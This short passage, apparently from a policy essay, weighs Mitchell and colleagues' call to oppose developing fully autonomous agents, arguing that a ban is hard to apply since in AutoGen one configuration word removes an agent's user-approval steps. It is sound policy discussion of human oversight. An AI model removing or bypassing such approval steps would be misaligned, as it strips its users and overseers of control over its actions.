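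Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents, not just deploying them. A rule against development would be hard to apply when autonomy depends on a setting. In AutoGen, a developer can change an agent from always consulting its user to never doing so by editing one word. A company that has built a capable agent with approval steps has therefore already built most of the fully autonomous version. A ban would have to either cover the underlying capability, which would also rule out many supervised agents, or control who can remove the approval steps and what the agent can reach without them.
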